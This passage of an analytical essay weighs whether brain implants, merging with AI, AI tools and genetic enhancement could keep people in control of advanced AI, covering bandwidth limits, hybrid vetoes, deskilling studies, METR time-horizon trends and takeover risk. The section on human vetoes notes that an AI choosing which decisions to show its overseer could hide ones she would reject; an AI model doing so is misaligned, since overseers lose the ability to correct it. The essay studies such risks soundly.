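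The figure of a billion bits per second for the senses is also open to dispute. Zheng and Meister base it largely on the light receptors in the eye. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate of only about 10 million bits per second for the signals the eye sends to the brain. The gap between sensation and behaviour is huge on either estimate, but it is a hundred times smaller on the second.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski make a more basic objection in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), arguing that Zheng and Meister's measure leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control that people need to keep their balance or handle an object. This is a good reason not to treat 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain. The objection matters less for the argument about AI, because reviewing an AI system's plan requires deliberate judgment, and recording more of the brain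 activity that controls a reviewer's balance would not help with that.

Musk's comparison is also flawed because his figures measure different things. A trillion bits per second is the raw capacity of a data link, while 100 is an estimate of what a person can meaningfully communicate. At one bit per character, an AI system writing 100 words per second would produce about 500 bits per second, which is 50 times as much as the fast typist but far less than a trillion. AI systems can exchange information in forms much denser than English, but a person overseeing them would still need a version she could follow.

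### What a person can confirm

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why reading more neurons may not let people express much more. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, distinguishes between what a device records, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what the user can confirm she meant to express.

An implant can record far more data than its user can communicate through it. In a 2024 data-compression challenge, Neuralink said its implant recorded about 200 million bits per second. The best users control a cursor at about 10 bits per second. Most of the recording is noise or brain activity unrelated to the cursor. Extra electrodes help the decoder find the useful signal and make fewer mistakes, so Jiang expects large gains at first, especially for people who cannot move.

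With better recordings, a decoder may also find words that the user considered and rejected, or a movement that she prepared but cancelled. It may detect an emotion before she is willing to admit it. This information could help someone manipulate her. None of it is a statement by her until she recognises it and decides to express it. Jiang argues that recognising and deciding will speed up least, because they depend on attention and working memory, which can handle only a few things at a time.

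Jiang uses a Rubik's cube to explain how a process as slow as human thought can produce complicated behaviour. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn next. Practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details. An implant could carry out those decisions faster, but the solver would still have to make them. Jiang also suggests that the brain's timing evolved to suit the body. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms run at similar speeds, perhaps because muscles also work at similar speeds across species.

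Jiang's paper is an argument and contains no new measurements. Nearly all the evidence on human information rates comes from people using their natural bodies, and Jiang accepts that people might have a faster stream of plans or ideas that nobody has measured. If researchers found one, Musk's case would be much stronger.

A user could also approve a lot of text with a single bit. An AI system might draft a 1,000-word letter from a few decoded words and ask whether to send it. But the user would have to read the letter to know what she was approving, which would take more than four minutes at 238 words per minute, the average reading speed that Xie and Alanwar cite. Paradromics' *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* asks whether people want AI to be the main force behind their thoughts and behaviour. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so it has a commercial reason to ask,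 but the question also applies to a minister who approves an AI system's plan without reading it.

### Writing to the brain

Controlling AI also requires people to take in information. Electrodes can stimulate the brain as well as record from it, and such stimulation already has medical uses. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic arm gripped something. With this artificial sense of touch, he picked up and moved objects in about half the time he took without it.

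Writing a skill into the brain would be much harder, and Jiang uses piano playing to show why. If engineers recorded a concert pianist's brain activity and reproduced it in a beginner's brain, the pattern would contain commands for the pianist's hands, which differ from the beginner's in size, strength and flexibility. It would also rely on the pianist's sense of touch and hearing to correct mistakes. A pianist acquires all this through years of noticing and correcting errors. Stimulation might shorten that practice by giving better feedback, but Jiang thinks it could not replace the practice.

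Someone who oversees AI needs factual knowledge and concepts more than manual skills, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write these into the brain. The brain stores a fact in the strengths of connections among many neurons rather than in one known place, and the pattern differs from person to person. Nobody knows how to work out which connections would have to change for a particular person to know how an electricity grid works, for example.

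The closest experiments have strengthened memories that people were already forming. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for new memories, while epilepsy patients did a picture-memory test. They then stimulated each patient with patterns based on that patient's own successful trials. The patients still had to see the pictures, but their recall improved by about 35 per cent.

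### Faster communication and better reasoning

An implant may let a person communicate faster without improving her judgment. Arbaugh can move a chess piece by thinking about it, but he still has to choose the move. Musk acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast that having to put an idea into a few words might help people work out what is essential. He expected people with faster connections to become "far more verbose", as programs became bloated when computers gained more memory.

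Reviewing an AI system's decisions also takes thinking time that an implant cannot remove. An official who needs five minutes to review each decision might spend one minute reading the file and recording her verdict, and four minutes thinking. If an implant made the reading and recording instantaneous, a system that made 1,000 decisions an hour would still need about 67 officials to review them, compared with 83 without implants. Only faster thinking or fewer decisions to review would reduce the number much further.

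Musk's most recent forecast about control is also based on intelligence, not bandwidth. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years (CEOInterviews, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He said the gap between AI and humans would be far wider than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". By this analogy, communicating faster with AI would not put humans in charge of it.

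The modest version of Musk's argument still holds despite these objections. People who could express themselves faster could give AI systems more examples and corrections, and paralysed experts could help oversee them. But some of the most important instructions are very short. Telling an AI system to stop takes one bit, and a healthy person can press a button in a fraction of a second. Most of the delay comes from noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do.

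## Merging with AI and thinking through AI tools

A faster connection between brains and computers would still leave the person and the AI system separate. Some advocates of merging want to end that separation, so that people no longer face a more capable rival.

### The case for merging

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, because only one can. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves unless they destroyed themselves first, and doubted that anyone could prevent it. Humanity could then either work out how to merge with the machines or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. Altman thought a merge was probably the best outcome.

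His argument assumes that AI will want to dominate. If developers could build AI without that aim, people would not need to merge with it. If they couldn't, connecting the AI to human brains might only give it another way to dominate. Humans also fight each other despite belonging to one species, and merged people might dominate those who had not merged.

Altman also wrote that the merge had already begun, but his evidence weakens the hope that people will stay in control. He said phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted he found the algorithms very hard to resist.

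In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicts that everyone will have AI assistants that can do the work of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thinks people can probably keep up with the resulting flood of information and invention only by augmenting their brains, mostly with devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that pick up the brain's electrical activity. He cites writing as a precedent because it let people follow chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. Ball concedes that nobody knows whether merging with AI would let humans keep pace, and he worries most that people may be unable to opt out.

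AI assistants differ from writing, which also changed how people think, because they can act on their own. Ball expects them to deal with one another in ways their owners may not understand in detail. Each owner would then be like a company director who cannot see what her staff are doing.

### Three kinds of merging

Altman counts both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as merging with AI. Others use the word to mean replacing the brain, part by part, with artificial components. The human's control over the AI differs in each case.

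If a brain implant only reads a person's signals, she still decides what to do, although the software may guess at some of what she meant. An implant that also stimulates her brain could influence her decisions. Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller warn in *AI as IA* that hackers might steal a user's brain data, take over whatever her implant controls, or control what it sends into her brain. In the last case, she could sincerely mean every order she gives and still be carrying out someone else's plan, and she might no longer want to turn the implant off even if she could.

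Gradual replacement may eventually leave no separate human to give orders. Human control would then depend on whether the resulting being is still the person who began the process, and on who designed the new parts.

Someone who relies on an AI assistant every day has an unaltered brain and full formal control, since she can refuse any suggestion, but she may rarely exercise that control. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper on natural, artificial and hybrid minds, likewise treats control as separate from how tightly the human is connected to the rest of the system. It describes tightly connected hybrids in which the human can still monitor, interpret and constrain the whole system, and equally tight ones in which the human has lost much of that ability.

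### Whether the slower part keeps a say

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that a human-AI hybrid would not keep humans in control for long. As the AI part improved, the slower human brain would become a bottleneck. The human would then lose her share of control, either because someone openly removed her or because her contribution no longer made a difference.

Suppose that in a human-AI hybrid, the AI needs a hundredth of a second for each decision and the human needs ten seconds. If the hybrid consults her every time, it makes about 360 decisions an hour, while the AI alone would make 360,000. Competitors would soon overtake the hybrid. But if it consults her on only one decision in a thousand, it still makes about 180,000 an hour. She can therefore hold a veto over the most important decisions even though she decides far more slowly than the AI.

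On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were selling to one another. An automatic five-second pause in trading of a major stock-index contract gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. The rule that triggered the pause was much simpler than the programs it stopped, but people had to write it in advance because nobody could have reacted quickly enough on the day.

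A veto is useful only if the system waits for it, or if people can reverse what the system has done. The human must also see the right decisions, because an AI that chooses which one in a thousand to show her can leave out the ones she would reject. Owners who compete on speed also have a reason to shorten the wait, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Regulation can counter that pressure by applying to every competitor, as it did when US regulators required trading pauses for individual shares after the 2010 crash. Yampolskiy's forecast is therefore plausible for hybrids that compete without such rules, but it does not follow merely from the human being slower.

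Yampolskiy also shows how control can shrink as an AI system becomes more helpful. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under what he calls explicit control stops at once, even on a motorway. A car with more common sense pulls over where it is safe. One with a good model of the passenger infers that she needs a toilet and drives to the nearest rest stop. In the most extreme case, the car takes her to the gym without being told to, because exercise would do her good. Ball hopes for a system that can express a user's wishes better than she can, which would be closer to this last kind of control. Whatever else a hybrid does for its user, it should stop at once when told to, as under explicit control.

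### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different objection, that merging might end the person it is meant to empower. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

Suppose the clinic does this in 60 monthly steps, each replacing a sixtieth of what the customer's brain does. After the first step, nearly everyone would say she is the same person. Each later step changes so little that none seems to be the one that kills her. Yet after the sixtieth, her brain does none of her thinking, and she may have gradually died and been replaced by something that remembers being her.

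Philosophers disagree about what has happened to her. Brain-based materialists hold that a person is her body and brain, and that her thoughts cannot move to another material. On their view, Merge kills her, even if nobody can say in which month she died. For people who believe in an immaterial soul, her survival depends on whether the soul stays with the new hardware, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out.

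Psychological theories are more favourable to merging. They hold that she survives if enough of her memories, beliefs and character continue, whatever they run on. But an upgrade large enough to match a superintelligence might change her memories and character too much for her to survive. The clinic could also run two copies of her mind. Both would remember her childhood, but they couldn't both be her, because they would be two people. On the view the philosopher Derek Parfit defends in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), she should care about whether someone continues her mental life rather than whether that person is her, and having two such successors is about as good as ordinary survival. People who think the self is an illusion have even less reason to refuse. They can judge Merge by how much happiness and suffering it causes.

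Supporters of merging often compare the mind to a program that can move from one computer to another. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A supporter could answer that a person is a program running on hardware, which does exist in time and cause things, but this leaves the problem of the two copies unsolved.

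Schneider has proposed a test of whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a part of the brain involved in conscious experience with a chip and ask the patient whether anything was missing. If she reported a loss, that kind of chip would have failed. A report that nothing was missing would be weaker evidence, because a chip that sent the right signals to the rest of her brain would make her say so whether or not she still felt anything. The test also cannot show whether she is still the same person, because a conscious copy would sincerely claim to be her.

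Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute, and they provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over chips that replace brain tissue. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider adds that AI companies should not be the ones to decide what form minds take.

The objection matters for control because enhancement is supposed to keep *humans* in charge. If the customers die, their successors are in charge, much like the handover to AI that Sutton expects. If they survive, whoever built the new parts still had a chance to shape how the customers reason and what they want. The objection is weak against a single memory implant, though, and weaker still against an AI assistant, because the user keeps all or nearly all of her brain.

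### When a tool becomes part of the mind

Some philosophers think people can merge with their tools without surgery. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that the notebook is part of his mind, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

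Erler and Müller summarise the conditions a tool must meet to count as part of a person's mind under the extended mind thesis. The person must have it reliably available, typically use it, get information from it easily, and accept that information more or less automatically. They apply these conditions to Theodore, who consults an AI system about moral choices and always follows its advice. Critics would say that his own moral reasoning will weaken, but if the adviser is part of his mind, he is still doing the reasoning. Erler and Müller point out that this reply fails if the extended mind thesis is false, and many philosophers reject it. They have more confidence in advisers that question the user, or that give reasons the user can examine and overrule.

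The thesis creates a problem for control even if it is true. Automatic acceptance helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but someone overseeing an AI system has to avoid accepting its output automatically. If a thief changed the address in the notebook, Otto would walk to the wrong street without suspecting anything. Theodore is in the same position if his adviser has a fault or serves the interests of the company that sells it.

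*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking only while she has it. Sometimes her own ability weakens while she uses it, so losing it leaves her worse off than before she had it. Translation software can be an extender if a translator works with it sentence by sentence, correcting it and learning where it fails. If she gives it a whole novel and just takes the result, she has outsourced the job. If she learns new techniques from the software and can then manage without it, she has internalised them.

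Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider a tool's lack of autonomy crucial to its being part of the user's mind, so an AI agent that works alone for hours is a poor candidate. As developers make AI more autonomous, less of it can merge with people in this way.

The 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo shows how little a person may control while producing superb results. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed stones where AlphaGo indicated, and AlphaGo won four of the five games. The employee could have put any stone somewhere else, but he had no better way of choosing. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and it won that game.

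### How well humans and AI work together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than apart. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers that came before today's language models.

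Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the AI it covered is probably older than the best systems of late 2026.

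A person can make a good AI system's results worse by overruling it. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its user changes 20 of its answers. If five of those 20 were wrong, she corrects five and spoils 15, and the score falls from 90 to 80. Overruling helps only when more than half of the answers she changes were wrong, which gets harder to achieve as the AI makes fewer mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in the 2024 analysis, human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was already better than the human, while collaboration helped more when the human was better.

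Teams in the newer analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the example, since someone with her own part to do spends less time overruling a system that does its part better than she would.

### Whether people lose skills

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen during colonoscopies. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that the study covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least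 one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after.

The drop may have had other causes. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients in the two periods, but could not rule out every difference. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished a comment by Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, and that the drop may have happened because the doctors were busier.

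A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
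|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After they stopped using AI, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, although some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully when they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone.

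People who are still learning have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it. A tutoring version that encouraged students to work on the problem raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not lower exam scores.

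A study of programmers found similar results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some developers AI help while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, a skill people need to supervise AI programmers.

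Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after about 15 minutes of AI help. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, about half of them with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The chatbot group solved 71 per cent of them, and the others solved 77 per cent. In the chatbot group, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much reasoning people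 had done themselves while they had help than on how often they had asked for it.

Not every trial found a loss of learning. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave AI to a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices. AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and they understood the tasks no less well immediately afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the short trials that found losses do not establish that the losses last. Those trials are good evidence that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them, but weak evidence that experts permanently forget what they already know.

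### Better results and better control

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. They gave ChatGPT and some training to a random selection of 573 consultants, who used it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than those without ChatGPT, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better at answering technical questions by themselves.

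A company that wants more data analysis may be content with that, but someone who has to control the AI needs to be able to notice when it is wrong. Overall scores can hide a lack of this ability, because a user who accepts every answer from an excellent system will score very well.

Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice test people's ability to catch AI errors more directly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the suggestions were right, but between 20 and 45 per cent when they were wrong. Experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but were still misled. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI system examined applications less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters whose system was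 deliberately imperfect. A more reliable system may therefore make the people overseeing it less likely to catch its remaining errors.

Better results with a tool therefore do not mean better control over it. The disappointing team scores also do not show that people should stop intervening, because an average counts every error equally. If failing to stop a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as stopping the system needlessly, an overseer should step in whenever she thinks the chance of disaster is above about one in 1,000. She would usually be wrong, and the system's average performance would suffer, but preventing a rare disaster would justify the needless stops.

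Having a person present is not enough to ensure human control. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that where the law forbids a fully autonomous system, a company could add a human who contributes nothing and takes the blame. A tool can still improve control if it helps people check another system, as a Lean kernel does for proofs. A second AI system could do the same for ordinary advice, as long as it does not share the faults of the AI giving the advice.

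Employers could also measure control directly. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons among the X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they catch. A hospital or ministry could similarly plant known errors in its AI system's advice. It could also have staff do some of the work without AI, so that they keep the skill needed to spot errors.

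## Whether enhancement would come in time and make AI safer

How soon enhancement would have to work depends on whether its aim is to keep pace with AI or to produce researchers able to solve the alignment problem. Keeping pace would require human ability to improve as fast as AI for as long as AI keeps improving. Solving alignment might take only one large improvement in a limited number of people, but it would have to come before anyone built a superintelligence.

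### How fast AI is improving

METR measures time horizons with tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers fit a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and read the horizon off that curve. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

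Three years contain ten periods of 3.6 months. If the trend lasted that long, the horizon would double ten times:

27 hours × 2¹⁰ = 27,648 hours.

That is a task of about 13 years at 2,080 working hours a year. A child born from an embryo chosen today would be two years old by then. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of genetic enhancement, estimates that an enhanced child born today would take at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

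The calculation illustrates a trend and is not a forecast. After 20 years of the same growth, the horizon would be millions of times the age of the universe, so the trend must end, or stop being meaningful, long before then. METR also warns against reading too much into a single horizon. The people it pays to do the tasks are new to each one, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

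The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons would grow by that much in a little over four months.

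A bigger problem for the trend may be that it overstates how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with findings from OpenAI's and Google's own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's chart, a factor of 41 would put them only about 19 months behind. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Even if horizons on real work doubled only once a year, they would still become about a million times longer in the 20 years it takes a child to grow up.

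AI has also begun to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached that estimate.

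### Whether people could keep pace

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement has no realistic chance of keeping up with AI. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare it to building a cyborg horse to match the fastest racing car. That could be done in principle, but the horse would not be ready before the cars were, even if engineers started on it 20 years before the first mass-market car. They don't expect brain implants to help either, because an AI could do whatever a person with an implant could do, but ten thousand times faster and while controlling a million computers. They add that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores knowledge, AI developers might exploit the half-understood results before anyone could use them to enhance people.

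The comparison with horses shows why people would lose a race against AI, but not that they would lose control of it, since drivers control cars they could never outrun. Keeping pace is essential only if one accepts the parity premise, or for work that only people nearly as able as the AI could judge.

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who helped found a laboratory for the genetics of intelligence at the Chinese company BGI, expects people and machines to become more intelligent together. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he describes a possible feedback loop. Able people invent better machine-learning methods, which help geneticists predict intelligence from DNA. Parents use those predictions to have even more able children, who improve the methods further. Hsu points out that a handful of exceptional people, including Turing and von Neumann, led the computer revolution.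 He also suspects that present-day humans may be unable to understand how advanced AI works, and would then struggle to keep improving it.

Hsu estimates that improving every relevant genetic variant at once could raise ability by about 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. IQ ranks people against each other, so the most intelligent of eight billion people would score only about 195. Nobody knows what a score of 1,000 would mean, or whether a brain with so many genetic changes would work.

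Hsu cited a survey in which experts expected AI to reach human-level ability around 2050, and he thought gene editing would by then have begun to produce people more able than any historical genius. AI has advanced much faster than the survey suggested, while embryo selection in 2026 offers a gain of a few IQ points. Better algorithms can improve the next AI model within months, but enhanced children would still take years to grow up. Even if enhancement came in time, Hsu expects ordinary people to lose the ability to comprehend what is going on around them, and he thinks machines may eventually surpass even the enhanced.

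### Whether enhanced researchers could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want society to invest much more in enhancement. They hope that people slightly more able than Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. Such people would still make mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident in a new field. Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before engineers saw its effects on the clocks in satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares want alignment researchers who can do this routinely, because they expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to kill everyone.

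They also argue that modestly enhanced people would be safer than an AI of similar ability, because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. The researchers would need to be able to design a superintelligence they understood, instead of producing one through training as companies do now, but they would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It* that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032. They think even researchers enhanced well past Einstein probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They call enhancement the most promising of several options after a halt to AI development, though they are very unsure it would work. They say people who dislike the idea can still join them in calling for the halt.

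Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They add that people could not train it specifically for alignment or check whether its proposals were safe. The claim about danger has become less convincing, because Claude found a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, and it didn't need the ability to overpower humanity to do so. A system can evidently be brilliant at one kind of problem without being as good at everything else.

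A better objection is that alignment plans are hard to check. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can do the same for a plan to align a superintelligence. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If AI overcomes this problem, it may solve alignment before any enhanced child grows up. If it instead produces plausible proposals that nobody can judge, researchers with better judgment would be extremely valuable.

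AI might instead speed up enhancement, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Hsu all suggest. For instance, it could help biologists make human eggs from stem cells or identify which genetic variants affect intelligence. But this would shorten only the laboratory work. Even if a method took five years to develop instead of 20, the babies it produced would still have to grow up.

Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment and now works on human intelligence amplification, expects adult methods to be slow as well. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) gives his reasons. Geneticists can learn from the DNA and abilities of people who are already alive, but a researcher testing a new treatment on an adult may wait a year for a single result. Researchers cannot use animals instead, because no test of animal intelligence translates well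 to humans. Volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, which can look like an effect of the treatment. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but no such project exists.

### The value of a late remedy

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if superintelligence arrives within 15 years. He doubts that anyone can be confident it will, because he thinks today's AI has mostly copied skills people had already demonstrated. That argument is harder to defend now that AI is finding proofs no human has written.

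He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if superintelligence will probably come first. Suppose that each year, if nobody has yet built a superintelligence, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will. The chance that nobody has built one after 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. After 50 years it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and more funding brought this forward to year 40, the risk of extinction would fall by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the risk would fall by about 1 point.

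Enhancement would still have some benefit even if superintelligence were especially likely soon. If the chance of superintelligence were 30 per cent in each of the next five years and 5 per cent a year after that, making AI safe by year 40 instead of year 50 would reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point. But Benson-Tilsen assumes in these examples that enhanced people are certain to succeed and that any superintelligence built before then kills everyone. If enhanced people had only a one in five chance of success, a reduction of 5 points would shrink to 1.

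By the same figures, enhancement could achieve little without a halt. If the chance of someone building a superintelligence is 5 per cent a year, the chance that it happens before year 40 is 87 per cent. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen therefore calls a pause or slowdown the top priority. He sees enhancement as one way to use the time a pause would provide.

### Risk per year and risk per transition

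Whether to seek that time depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in a particular condition, so it grows with time. In an example from EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition and, according to the same article, does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The transition to a world with superintelligence plausibly poses a step risk.

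Suppose that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and that an aligned superintelligence would end those threats. Suppose also that building a superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that 50 years of preparation would reduce this to 10 per cent. If people wait, they have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the 50 years and then a 90 per cent chance of surviving the superintelligence. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or about 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they build it now, so they should wait.

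If the other threats have a 0.5 per cent chance each year, humanity has a 78 per cent chance of surviving the 50 years. The total risk of waiting rises to about 30 per cent, so building the superintelligence now would be safer. Waiting is also worse if people waste the time. If the risk of the transition is still 20 per cent after 50 years, the total risk is about 24 per cent even with the smaller yearly threat.

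*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers combined. It lists cognitive enhancement as something that could make AI less dangerous. War could make AI more dangerous, and so could a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep improving during a pause and allow a sudden leap in AI when it ends. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom said a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence.

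The choice between now and later assumes that someone can control the timing. Without a halt that governments can enforce, there is a chance each year that some developer will take the step before anyone is ready. The danger from AI then grows with time, as a state risk does, which is why Benson-Tilsen can express it as a percentage per year.

### Whether more intelligent people would make AI safer

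Even if enhanced people arrived in time, they might increase the danger from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under the name tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In a companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects every reason he can think of that HIA might increase that risk. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause".

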